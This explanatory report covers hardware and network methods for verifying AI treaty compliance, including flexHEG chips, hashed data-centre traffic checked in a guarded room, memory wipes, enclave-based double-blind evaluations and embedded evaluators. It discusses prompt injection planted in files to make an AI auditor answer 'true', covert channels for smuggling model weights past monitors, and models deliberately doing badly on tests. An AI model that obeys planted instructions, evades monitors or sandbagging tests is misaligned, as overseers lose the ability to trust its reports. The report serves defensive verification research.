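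A state could also take older chips out of service. Scher and Thiergart note that this is easy to confirm, because AI chips need racks, cooling and network equipment to run. For example, a camera could show the chips stacked on a table without this equipment.

### Who could change the rules or switch off the chips

AI methods change quickly, so the rules in a guarantee processor would need updates. On a phone, the manufacturer alone decides which updates to accept, but a flexHEG could require signatures from several parties, for example four out of five states. The device would hash the new software, check each signature against its list of authorised signers, and install the update if at least four different signers had signed it. Changing a number in an existing rule might need fewer signatures than replacing the whole program.

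The parties also have to decide what happens if an owner doesn't install an update. This hardly matters if the device only produces reports, because each report includes the version of the rules it refers to. But if the device also enforces the rules, an owner could avoid a new rule by keeping the old software. Petrie and colleagues therefore suggest that the guarantee processor could block the chip unless it receives regular updates, perhaps every three months.

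A verification device could also be used to disable the chips it monitors. Petrie and colleagues keep the self-destruct mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. But the chips also stop working without regular signed updates, which creates a slower way to disable them. If four of five states must sign each update, no single state can impose a new rule, but any two can stop the chips by refusing to sign. A state that depended on those chips for its economy or defence would have good reason to fear this.

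One safeguard is a basic set of rules that nobody can revoke, which would keep the chips running at reduced speed if the updates stopped. Petrie and Aarne find it hard to choose that speed, because it must be low enough for the limits to matter but high enough to protect the owner. If the fallback software had a security flaw, nobody could fix it without the owner's cooperation.

Baker and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the inspected state issues the permits for its own chips, using a few known devices that the verifier monitors. The verifier would see every permit but couldn't refuse one. The devices could still be sabotaged, so the state would keep spares in a secure place.

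The argument for an off switch is that it might stop a government that no penalty would deter. But a country that makes its own chips could leave an agreement based on off switches by making new chips without them.

The original idea went further. In *flexHEG*, a talk on the security requirements, Dalrymple (2025) wanted devices that their owners could trust and that couldn't be used for covert surveillance. The chip would enforce rules agreed by several states without reporting anything to anyone, and those rules would limit what later rules could do. Petrie and colleagues, Dalrymple among them, concluded that early versions probably couldn't achieve this. The software would have to be almost flawless, and engineers would have to precisely define terms like "backdoor" and "kill switch" before they could prohibit such features in future updates. Petrie and colleagues now think the best way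 to preserve the spirit of the idea is probably to use the devices mainly for verification, without forced updates. Rival states also seem more likely to accept that version, since it gives no state control over another's chips.

### How long it would take, and what exists

Estimates of the time needed vary widely, partly because they measure different things.

| Hardware | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
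| One version of flexHEG, designed and tested, ready to add to existing chips | Under 2 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Secure enclaves on AI chips | 1–4 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Chips that stop working after tampering | 1–5 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| flexHEG added to existing chips or firmware, if this proves straightforward | 2–4 years | Petrie and Aarne |
| flexHEG built into new chips, until these replace older ones in leading AI work | 3.7–7.9 years | Petrie and Aarne |

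For the last estimate, Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to change all the leading chip designs, then another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the previous generation to become too weak for frontier development. They start counting only when a manufacturer begins serious work. The estimate for purpose-built verification chips, mentioned alongside the zero-knowledge blueprint, is longer, at six to ten years.

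Petrie and Aarne think an outside group could develop a working version for $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for the separate parts add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining them. A large data centre costs far more than $100 million, so money is probably a smaller obstacle than getting chip manufacturers and data-centre owners to install the finished version.

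By April 2025, developers had built a flexHEG prototype that measured a chip's power use and had published a limited version of the signed training records. No complete flexHEG appears to have been made public by October 2026.

The pilots under way in mid-2026 used ordinary Nvidia chips, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, in which the hardware company Amodo describes its own work and that of the startup Lucid Computing. Lucid was running a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo was building a system for a rack of H200s that combines network taps with DiFR, a method of checking a model's answers. The system gets its evidence from the cables and from repeated calculations, so the AI chips don't have to report on themselves.

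## Hashed records of data centre traffic, checked in a jointly guarded room

A secret computation is of little use to the prover until its results leave the building, so it makes sense to collect evidence from the cables. Cankaya and colleagues based their 2026 design on this idea. In their design, a Secure Gateway Device sits on every cable between a data centre's AI chips and the outside world and hashes the content of everything that passes. The prover must be able to show later that declared work produced this traffic. Cankaya's working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute adds the checking room, where computers would test the prover's explanations.

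The check tests whether a known data centre did only what the prover declared. The gateway doesn't stop undeclared work, but it is meant to make the results very hard to smuggle out.

### One question to a chatbot

When a customer asks a chatbot how to prune an apple tree, the question crosses the internet encrypted, and the company's computers decrypt it at the entrance to the data centre. The gateway sits just behind these computers, so it receives readable text. The text arrives in packets, each with a header containing delivery details and a payload containing the content.

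The sender of a packet can freely choose some of the values in its header and could use them to hide a message. One hidden bit per connection, at 1,000 connections a second, would add up to about 10 megabytes a day. A part of the gateway called the active warden prevents this by overwriting the values. The new values have to be random, because outsiders who could predict them might hijack a connection. But if one side picked the random numbers, it could hide messages in them.

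The two sides therefore generate the numbers together, using a coin-flip protocol. Each side's device commits to a string of bits, and then both reveal their strings. The result has a 0 wherever the two strings agree and a 1 wherever they differ, so 1011 from the prover and 0110 from the verifier give 1101. Each side must commit before seeing the other's string, so neither can control the result. The devices do this in advance so that packets don't have to wait.

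The warden also delays packets briefly, for 10 milliseconds in the researchers' example, and releases them on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries little information. The gateway hashes the payloads in groups and sends only the hashes to the verifier, over a separate fibre. Both sides record when each hash arrives. The gateway doesn't add its own timestamps, because someone could hide information in their last digits.

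The answer leaves by the same route, often one token per packet. Suppose the gateway hashes 150 packets at a time. If the answer about the apple tree has 120 tokens and the next customer's answer has 70, the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. The prover stores both conversations and notes which parts went into which hash. It can give the verifier a simplified version of these notes that only labels one range of hashes as chatbot answers and another as a file download. The verifier can then choose what kind of record to check, and the check in the guarded room will show whether the labels are true.

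### How each side watches the other's devices

The verifier supplies the device that computes the hashes, so the prover needs to know that the device sends nothing else. An optical splitter on the fibre to the verifier gives the prover a copy of every hash, which the prover can compare with hashes of its own record of the traffic. The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together so that part of the light in one passes into the other. It contains no electronics, and either side can examine it under a microscope.

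The verifier's device might still hide information in the timing of the hashes, or in properties of the light that an ordinary receiver ignores. To prevent this, the hashes pass through a device belonging to the prover, which turns the light into an electrical signal and sends it out again as fresh light on its own schedule. The prover's device could change the hashes, so another splitter returns a copy of that device's output to the verifier's device, which checks that the hashes are unchanged.

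Only one side needs to trust each processor, because the other side can check everything the processor sends. The splitters and other optical parts are the only components that both sides must trust.

#### Guessing the text behind a hash

A hash hides text only if the verifier can't guess the text. A state faces the same problem when it uses a hash to commit to its number of chips. If the gateway hashed every packet separately and each packet contained just one token in a predictable format, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens and compare the results with the records to recover the text token by token.

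Longer pieces of text are harder to recover from their hashes. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a single chip as fast as Bitcoin-mining hardware could try every three-token sequence in a month. If it tried only the 1,000 most likely tokens at each step, it could recover sequences of nearly seven tokens. They therefore suggest putting at least ten tokens in each packet, or hashing about 100 packets at a time.

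Even then, the verifier could probably tell from the number of hashes roughly how busy the data centre was.

### Inside the checking room

Months later, the verifier picks the hash that covers the apple-tree answer. The room contains at least three small groups of computers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They have different suppliers, hardware and software, so that one flaw is unlikely to affect them all. In Cankaya's preferred version, the room is inside the prover's data centre, so the secret data never leaves the site, even in encrypted form. The check works like this:

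1. The verifier sends the hash into the room over a one-way link. The receiving end has no laser, so it can't send anything back.
2. The prover supplies the traffic behind the hash, in this case the two conversations, and whatever the computers need to repeat the calculation. Every group receives the same input.
3. Each group reassembles the conversations and confirms that they give the right hash.
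4. Each group re-runs the model and compares the result with the recorded answer.
5. Each group checks whether the work was allowed, for example whether the model is on an approved list.
6. The groups compare verdicts. If they agree, the room releases the verdict, and both sides receive a copy through splitters like those at the gateway.

If the check finds nothing suspicious, the verdict may contain only the hashes that the verifier asked about. If it finds suspicious data, the verdict can identify that data by its hashes without revealing the text.

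A computer simple enough for its owner to trust fully would be too slow to run a large AI model. Cankaya therefore gives each party a simple computer that controls ordinary, untrusted AI chips. The simple computer sends the chips the customer's question but not the recorded answer, then compares their answer with the recorded one. Rigged chips couldn't copy an answer they had never received, so they would have to do the calculation.

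Checking a model against an approved list is straightforward, but deciding whether a conversation was part of a forbidden influence campaign takes judgement. Cankaya suggests using AI models as inspectors. They would have to resist prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in the records to mislead the AI that reads them. Because the prover keeps the records, the verifier could recheck old ones with better software, and a cheater can't know what that software will detect.

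Zero-knowledge proofs are Cankaya's backup plan. If they become practical enough, they would make the room unnecessary.

### Three ways a check can fail

| What happens | What it could mean | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The prover can't supply the traffic, or the traffic gives a different hash | The prover has lost, changed or withheld a record | The prover fails the check outright |
| The re-run gives a different answer | The declared settings were false, the equipment failed, or the chips were doing something else | An investigation |
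| The computers in the room disagree | One of them is faulty, or someone has tampered with it | The room releases nothing, and an investigation begins |

When the computers disagree, the verifier receives no verdict, but the lack of a verdict can itself leak information. Suppose the verifier secretly programs its computer to give a wrong verdict whenever the model in the room has more than a trillion weights. If the other computers disagree with it, the room releases nothing, and the verifier learns that the model is above that size. Each deliberate fault can reveal one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question.

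Stealing model weights this way would be hopeless, since a one-terabyte model contains eight trillion bits. But 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions can distinguish about a million possibilities, and for some military secrets one answer might be enough. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate before treating them as suspicious. The limit can't be zero, because computers sometimes fail even when nobody is cheating.

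The prover could abuse the same rule by making its own computer disagree whenever the evidence looks bad. This would block the verdict but also trigger an investigation. Cankaya doesn't specify how the investigation would work, and deciding whether a fault was deliberate is partly a political problem.

### A data centre that both sides have checked

Harack and colleagues at Oxford made a related proposal in 2025. They would also monitor the boundary of a cluster, or "digital perimeter", using devices that record hashes of the traffic crossing it. But their plan includes a mutually verified data centre, which both sides have inspected and are prepared to trust.

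Such a facility could serve as the checking room. If both sides trusted the same computers, they wouldn't need three groups to agree, and no one could leak a bit by making the groups disagree. Large AI models would also be easier to run there than on Cankaya's small trusted computers.

That level of trust is hard to reach. Cankaya and colleagues cite an April 2026 survey, co-written by Harack, of ways to check how chips are designed and manufactured. The survey concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Some hidden flaws also could not be repaired once the chips were in use. If a rigged chip got into the shared facility, there might be no rival computer to expose it. Cankaya's design is more complicated to operate, but probably safer until inspectors can reliably check a chip. The two approaches could also be combined, with both sides inspecting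 the chips in the checking room and still comparing their results.

### What could still get past the gateway

The researchers estimated how much hidden information could leave a data centre with 200,000 chips working at full capacity, assuming that the prover controlled all the answers.

| Possible route | Estimated capacity | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Small deviations in the model's answers | About 40 million bits a second | Reproduce the answers exactly when checking them |
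| The number and order of packets | About 2,000 bits a second from the number alone on one fast link, and possibly much more from the order | Fix the number of packets per connection and the order in which they leave |
| Interrupted answers blamed on faulty hardware | About 1,000 bits a day | Look for unusual failure rates, or add random interruptions |

The largest estimate is based on Rinberg and colleagues' method of checking answers, which left room for about 0.1 hidden bits per token. The data centre would produce 400 million tokens a second, so those bits could carry out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Rinberg and colleagues estimated more than 200 days, but they assumed a model about as large as one day's traffic, and this data centre would send out far more than a terabyte a day.

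The gateway can't remove these deviations, because they are part of the answer the customer receives. The design therefore depends on exact re-execution, which Cankaya has shown for inference on several open models but not yet for training.

With this route closed, a secret model would be difficult to get out of the data centre, and nobody outside could secretly make much use of it, because its answers would also have to pass through the gateway. But some secret work could have a very short result, such as whether a new training method worked better. Cankaya and colleagues accept that they can't block every bit, so the verifier also needs to check whether the chips had time for undeclared work. It could compare the chips' capacity with the declared work, or monitor the links inside the data centre. The design also doesn't limit hidden messages sent into the data centre.

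A verifier also has to account for traffic unrelated to customers, such as engineers' remote logins, servers loading files, and status reports from management software. Cankaya lists as an open question how much of this traffic a prover could explain. A treaty might have to restrict data that no one can verify, such as exact chip temperatures.

### Wiping the chips' memory

A secret training run has to store its partly trained model somewhere between sessions. Periodically overwriting all the memory in the prover's computers erases anything stored there. The verifier needs proof that the memory has been overwritten, without having to trust those computers.

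*Memory Wipes*, a post by samdorey on Amodo's blog, describes a test in which the verifier sends a random starting number and the prover uses it to calculate enough values to fill all the memory. The verifier then asks for the values at random locations and allows only about a millisecond for each reply. If the prover has kept a secret file in part of the memory, it won't have the values that belong there.

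It also doesn't have time to recalculate missing values, because each value depends on many others. In the tests, the main processor could compute about 41,000 hashes in a millisecond, so samdorey chose a calculation in which replacing a missing value takes at least 65,536 hashes. If a secret file took up 1% of the memory, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of 300 random questions asked about that part of the memory.

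All the memory has to be full at the same time, or the prover could move the file from one part to another. The operating system also makes the wipe difficult, because it needs some memory itself and crashes if the wipe overwrites that memory.

| Test or estimate | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer | More than 1,900 of 2,000 megabytes of working memory wiped, and all of an attached disk | Measured |
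| Filling a one-terabyte disk | About 1 hour 35 minutes | Measured |
| One tray of Nvidia GB200 chips, without disks | 43 minutes | Scaled up from tests on a server with H200 chips |
| The same tray with 15 terabytes of disks | Possibly more than 24 hours | Scaled up from the single disk |

The times for working memory are corrected figures, because the original post left out part of the security requirement. Disks are the main obstacle. The test disk was advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second but averaged about 160 over the whole terabyte. Writing to several disks at once might help, as might keeping a data centre's storage separate from its AI chips.

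samdorey expects a minimal operating system to leave less than one gigabyte unwiped. That would be enough space for a model with about a billion weights at 8 bits each, but not for a leading one. Network switches also have memory, and the tests did not cover them.

### Guards, shielding and noise

This depends on the tapped cables being the only way in or out. Cankaya assumes that the two sides continuously monitor the outside of the building, the cables, and everyone who enters or touches the equipment. Inspectors would also closely examine random samples of the optical parts and sensors. Seals and cameras would help, but he doesn't expect seals to be enough against a capable state in the near future.

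Computers also emit radio waves and sound and cause small changes in their power supply, any of which might carry a signal. Cankaya proposes shielded enclosures, power-line filters and devices that add noise to drown out weak signals. The verifier would supply sensors to detect anything unusual, but these could send out only an alarm.

For a whole data centre, he thinks it much more realistic to keep hidden signals below a few thousand bits a second than to eliminate them. At 1,000 bits a second, sending out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years. The checking room needs stricter protection because computers made by the verifier handle the prover's weights and customer data there, and even a few leaked bits could matter. But the room might need only three server racks, so it would be easier to protect than a whole data centre.

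The guards are also a risk for the prover, because the verifier could recruit one of them. Cankaya suggests using teams of guards from different backgrounds who watch one another.

He expects layers of defence to deter a cheater who can't risk being caught even once. But he points out that a state could build a copy of the whole system and practise on it in secret. The state would then try only the methods that had worked reliably, so combining each layer's chance of detecting an unpractised cheater would overstate the protection.

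### Costs and storage

*The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya) estimates that the parts for taps at the edge of a data centre with 200,000 chips would cost about $885,000, even with 100 times the expected traffic. The paper compares this with xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which cost an estimated $9.3 billion. The taps would add about 0.01% to that.

Storage would cost more. Cankaya and colleagues consider 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second. In a year, the prover would have to store about 1.26 million terabytes on disks costing about €22.5 million, which they expect to be less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. Most of the data would be formatting, because services often add about 200 bytes of it to each token. The prover has to keep this formatting or be able to recreate it exactly, because otherwise the hash wouldn't match.

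The verifier would need about 200 petabytes of storage if the gateway hashed every packet separately. Hashing 100 packets at a time would reduce this to two petabytes and make the text harder to guess.

These are upper limits, and compression could greatly reduce them. The prover also has to keep customers' conversations for as long as the treaty requires, which may be a harder problem. Data retention laws differ between countries, and a company that deleted a conversation at a customer's request could fail a later check.

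#### Following a training run

The apple-tree question passes through the gateway on its way in and out, but most of the traffic in a training run stays inside the data centre. The verifier could put a larger boundary around the whole cluster, or tap the internal links as well. Cankaya estimates that tapping the links to storage would add about 0.3–0.5% to the cost of the data centre, and tapping the optical links between groups of chips would add 0.2–1.5%. The verifier would have to sample the traffic on the optical links because there is too much to record in full.

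Neighbouring chips often exchange data over copper wires, whose traffic a glass splitter can't copy. Google connects more than 9,000 of its chips in a single group, so an entire training run could take place without crossing a tap between groups. Tapping the copper links would probably require help from the equipment makers and at least a year before production could start. The taps at the edge and on the links to storage would therefore have to provide most of the evidence about training.

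Cankaya's working paper aims to keep the cost of the whole system below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. The estimates for taps and disks fit within that, but they don't include guards, shielding or the checking room.

### What exists so far

No one appears to have built a complete version of the gateway and checking room by October 2026. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation that processed about 39 megabits a second, roughly 2,500 times slower than one fast data-centre link. They expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

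Some of the hardware needed already runs at full speed. The German stock exchange in Frankfurt uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic, partly because regulators need reliable records. Researchers at Rice University have built a fast active warden, which alters traffic to disrupt hidden messages, but all its users have to trust the same device. Neither system had to withstand a government with physical access to the building.

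Amodo's H200 pilot is the closest to Cankaya's design, because it combines network taps with re-execution. Amodo is also working on packet hashing and memory wipes. Apart from the memory tests, Amodo doesn't appear to have published results from the pilot.

Lucid Computing's test site is at a government-funded research institute in Europe. The company's own account, *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, describes an 18-month project on two servers with 16 H100 chips in total. The first version is meant to check where the chips are, how the institute uses them and which model is loaded.

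It uses signed reports from the chips, power measurements, and traffic statistics recorded by network cards. It never copies or stores the full traffic, so it won't test Cankaya's combination of hashes and a checking room. The company's targets include using power measurements to estimate the amount of computing to within 10% and detecting when someone moves the chips without permission.

The institute does not tell Lucid Computing in advance how it plans to attack the system. No results appear to be public yet. The company says the system is not ready for a treaty and that nobody has worked out how to scale it from two servers to 100,000 chips.

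Lucid Computing's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* also offers researchers free access to a smaller site in Sunnyvale, California. The site has one equipment cabinet and no guarantee of AI chips, so it is better suited to testing cables, power measurements and access controls than to re-running large models.

Amodo also grades progress across the field. According to Lucid Computing, Amodo rates physical security, the installation of taps and the security of re-execution servers as "not on track". Independent attacks on re-execution systems had not started. Lucid Computing plans to build its own re-execution system for teams at its partners' research clusters to attack.

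## Testing a secret model with secret tests

Records of a data centre's work can show which model ran there, but not whether that model is dangerous. A treaty might therefore require every large model to pass an agreed test before release, such as a set of questions about making biological weapons. The developer would want to keep the model's weights secret, and the tester would want to keep the questions secret.

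Outside testers often send their questions through the developer's own service and rely on a promise not to keep them. Questions can also get into training data by accident. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) cite a study that found strong evidence of this in about half of 31 models. They know of no outside tester who has received a leading model's weights so that a test could stay secret.

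### A test that neither side can watch

Their solution is to bring the model and the questions together in a secure enclave:

1. One side rents a computer with an enclave. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
2. The chip signs hashes of the enclave's software, together with a new public key for encrypted messages.
3. Each side checks that the hashes match the software it agreed to. It also sends a random number that the signed report must include, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
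4. The developer encrypts the weights and the program that runs the model, so that only this enclave can read them. The tester does the same with the questions and the scoring program.
5. Both sides approve the programs, and the enclave runs the test.
6. The enclave releases the score and shuts down, which destroys the key to its memory.

Both sides can read most of the enclave's software in advance. Anyone can rebuild it from the public source code and check that it gives the same hash.

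The developer's program may reveal the model's architecture, but the tester needs to know that it won't copy the questions. Trask and colleagues let the developer hide parts of the program. Software then confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from a public list, such as adding or multiplying grids of numbers, and that none of these functions can send data out of the enclave. The tester can hide parts of the scoring program in the same way.

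Both sides still have to trust that the chip manufacturer and the owner of the computer won't work together against them. Enclaves also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 problems in one enclave-based AI service, eight of them serious. Rival states might therefore prefer a jointly guarded checking room. A zero-knowledge proof of the score would need neither an enclave nor a guarded room, but in zkLLMPoT the tester has to show the developer the questions.

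### From five questions to a commercial model

In 2024, the nonprofit OpenMined worked with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute to try a test meant to keep both the model and the test data secret. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that they used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology data set as stand-ins for the secrets. The test ran in an H100 enclave on Microsoft's cloud. It took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which moving the files and running the model took 71 seconds. People spent the rest agreeing on what to run. The model's architecture was visible throughout.

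Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a version on Amazon's cloud in *Attestable Audits* (2025) and tested the eight-billion-weight Llama 3.1. Their enclave had no AI chip and little memory, so they compressed the weights to 4 bits each. They ran 500 prompts from each of three public tests, including MMLU, a general-knowledge exam.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU score |
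|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave on an ordinary processor, 4-bit model | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| The same number of processor cores without an enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Nvidia L40S chip without an enclave, 16-bit model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

For 500 answers of 200 tokens each, the enclave would need about 15 hours and the Nvidia chip about eight minutes. Schnabl and colleagues put the enclave's cost at 21.7 times that of the Nvidia chip, but that figure is for a processor without an enclave. By their own prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the chip. They expect an AI chip with an enclave to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times.

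In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot with real secrets on both sides. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models, ran in an H100 enclave. The industry group MLCommons supplied one set of private questions, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute supplied another, on content that would be harmful in Singapore. The pilot used OpenMined's software, PySyft. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers couldn't see the weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts or the answers.

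Google's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), presents this as a way to test models without either side giving up its secrets. But the enclave ran on Google's own cloud, so Google both developed the model and owned the computer. The testers had to rely on the chip manufacturers to keep Google out. That may be acceptable for a commercial test, but a state testing a rival's model would want the computer somewhere else, or under joint guard.

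The pilot also doesn't show that the method works for the largest models, which have to run on many chips at once. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues noted that Nvidia's enclaves couldn't yet span several chips. The 2024 pilot's organisers warned that the timing of messages between enclaves might reveal information about the model. The figure of less than 5% overhead for an H100 enclave comes from Nvidia, not the pilot. NIST, the American standards agency, also plans to use PySyft for AI evaluations, which may provide more evidence.

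### Checking that customers get the tested model

A developer could submit a harmless model for testing and release a different one. In Attestable Audits, the enclave prevents this by hashing the weights, the questions and the scoring program, then signing a statement that links the hashes to the score. The statement goes into a public log. When the developer deploys the model, a second enclave hashes the weights again and runs them only if the hash matches. Each answer to a customer comes with a signed statement linking it to the tested model and its score.

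If the service runs on chips without enclaves, a verifier could regenerate a sample of its answers with the tested weights. Either method works well as long as the model stays the same.

However, companies keep changing their models by compressing the weights to save money, correcting unwanted behaviour or training on new material. Each change to the weights produces a new hash, which doesn't show whether the change was trivial or made a safe model dangerous. Even a short round of training can change what a model refuses to do. New instructions, filters or tools can also change its behaviour without changing the weights, so the commitment would have to cover these too.

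Schnabl and colleagues have a partial solution for compression. An enclave compresses the model and signs a statement that the compressed version came from the full one. They treat a test of the compressed version as a valid approximation of a test of the full one. But the compressed Llama scored 7.5 percentage points lower on MMLU than the 16-bit version, partly because of other differences in the set-up. If a test of dangerous knowledge showed a similar gap, the compressed model might pass when the full one would fail.

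A stricter rule would require a new test after every change, but a developer who can repeat the test can also choose the best result. Trask and colleagues mention an AI company that tried 27 private versions of a model on a public ranking site and then published the top scorer. If each of 27 unsafe versions has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^27, or about 75%. The log would therefore have to include failed tests, and the treaty would have to limit the number of attempts.

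### An AI auditor with four possible answers

Some rules need an auditor who can read a company's private files, for example to find out whether its code contains a required safety check. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) gives this job to an AI model that reads the files but can reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error".

Before the audit, the prover commits to its files by giving the auditor a hash of each one. The verifier uses its own AI model to break a large question into smaller ones. To answer each smaller question, the auditor can list, search and read the files, up to an agreed number of requests. A filter blocks any reply that isn't one of the four permitted words, and the verifier never sees the reasons for the reply.

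#### How much the answers reveal

A choice among four answers carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information, so N answers carry at most 2N bits. Rowstron suggests a limit of about 40 questions per session, or about 80 bits.

An audit with 1,000 answers could reveal up to 2,000 bits, or 250 bytes, about two or three sentences of text. Copying a one-terabyte model at that rate would take four billion audits. A training method is much easier to steal, because a rival may already know most of it. Suppose the rival is missing 100 settings, each with about 1,000 plausible values. Identifying each value takes about 10 bits, so all 100 would take about 1,000 bits, half of what one audit could reveal.

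Rowstron says 80 bits are too few to reveal a 256-bit encryption key, but that limit applies to a single session. A verifier who could ask about one bit of the key at a time would have the whole key after seven sessions, so the two sides also need a limit for the whole treaty. Rowstron suggests the prover could approve each question beforehand. This would block questions about keys and settings, but it would also reveal to the prover what the verifier suspects.

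An ordinary test score reveals much less. The total on a 1,000-question test has 1,001 possible values, which is about 10 bits, and a pass-or-fail result is one bit. But the two sides should agree on how to round the score, because a dishonest scoring program could hide about 50 bits in a number with 15 decimal places.

These limits cover only the content of the answers, and the time the auditor takes to answer might reveal more. Rowstron suggested a fixed delay of, say, 20 minutes per answer but did not build it. With that delay, 40 questions would take more than 13 hours.

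#### How well it worked

Rowstron tested the auditor on the published code of 21 computer science projects, treating the code as secret. Each audit covered five broad questions and took 20 to 85 minutes. Whenever the verifier had the wrong paper for the code, the auditor found that the two didn't match. In an audit of Rowstron's own project, the auditor found that the draft paper described a limit on questions that was not yet in the code.

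The auditor was less reliable on questions of judgement. Three of the five questions, such as whether the code seemed complete and tested, did not depend on the paper, so their answers should have stayed the same when Rowstron repeated the audits with the wrong papers. But 18 of the 63 answers (29%) changed. Rowstron gives the figure as less than 20%, apparently by counting all five questions. In one project, the auditor judged the code complete and tested, but a second AI tool with full access found that the source files were empty.

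The privacy was partly simulated, because Rowstron's computer had no suitable enclave and he had to emulate one. The auditor also sent what it read to Google's Gemini 3 Pro over the internet. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system closer to the intended design, which runs open-weight models on private text inside a real H100 enclave while a second model from a different developer supervises them. Open-weight models are weaker than the best commercial ones, which is why Rowstron used Gemini.

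A prover could also hide instructions in the files, telling the auditor to answer "true". Rowstron doesn't think this can be prevented without making the audit worse. Instead, the two sides sign a chain of hashes covering everything the auditor read, so the trick leaves evidence. But the prover keeps the files, and the detailed report is encrypted with the prover's key. A court might force a company to disclose both, but a state could refuse, leaving the verifier with only a favourable answer and a hash.

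### A correct score on a poor test

An enclave can show that a model got a certain score on certain questions, but not that the questions measure danger. If a model gives no dangerous answers on a test of 1,000 questions, that is good evidence that it would give them to fewer than about 0.3% of similar questions. At a rate of 0.3%, a persistent user might still get a dangerous answer about once in 330 attempts. The test is much weaker evidence of how the model would respond to other kinds of question, or to a user who has spent weeks learning to get around its refusals.

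Testers are cautious about what their results mean. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure that results reveal much outside the tested setting. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that tests become less accurate as AI systems become more complex. Schnabl and colleagues also cite research showing that models can deliberately do badly on tests.

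Secrecy makes a poor test harder to notice. If only the score leaves the enclave, no expert can read the answers and find a mistake in the marking. In the Llama test, for example, the score was 51.4% when answers the program couldn't interpret counted as wrong, and 57.4% when they were left out. A similar fault in a test for dangerous abilities could make a model look safer than it is. The developer also can't check whether secret questions are fair, so a hostile state could write a test that every foreign model would fail. A trusted third party could read the questions beforehand, but it would then know them.

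### Evaluators with desks inside the company

People who work inside a company can look for problems that no test was designed to find, by reading incident reports and asking an engineer why a training run went wrong. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in outside evaluators and let them publish their main findings. OpenAI soon made a similar promise.

Both companies then worried that evaluators would take secrets to competitors, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Reuters' sources said both companies still wanted strict control in early October over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve whole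 reports.

The first agreements differ considerably. The table draws on Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) and thezvi's commentary *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR and Apollo Research are organisations that test AI models.

| | METR at Anthropic (announced 15 October) | Apollo Research at OpenAI (signed 16 November) |
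|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and staff chosen by OpenAI |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legal advice and, in most cases, model architecture | Information that is technically hard to provide, a security risk or a trade secret |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can remove details in narrow categories agreed in advance | OpenAI can ask for confidential details to be removed, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

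OpenAI also signed agreements with METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying assessors get some of the same internal resources as its researchers. Mother Jones and thezvi conclude that this falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

Another concern is whether evaluators are independent of the companies they test. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already ran a joint business group. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, according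 to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

Small teams can also read only a fraction of what a large company produces. A security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* doubts that six people can audit a leading AI company. The outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents after the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face had six days on site. They left much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

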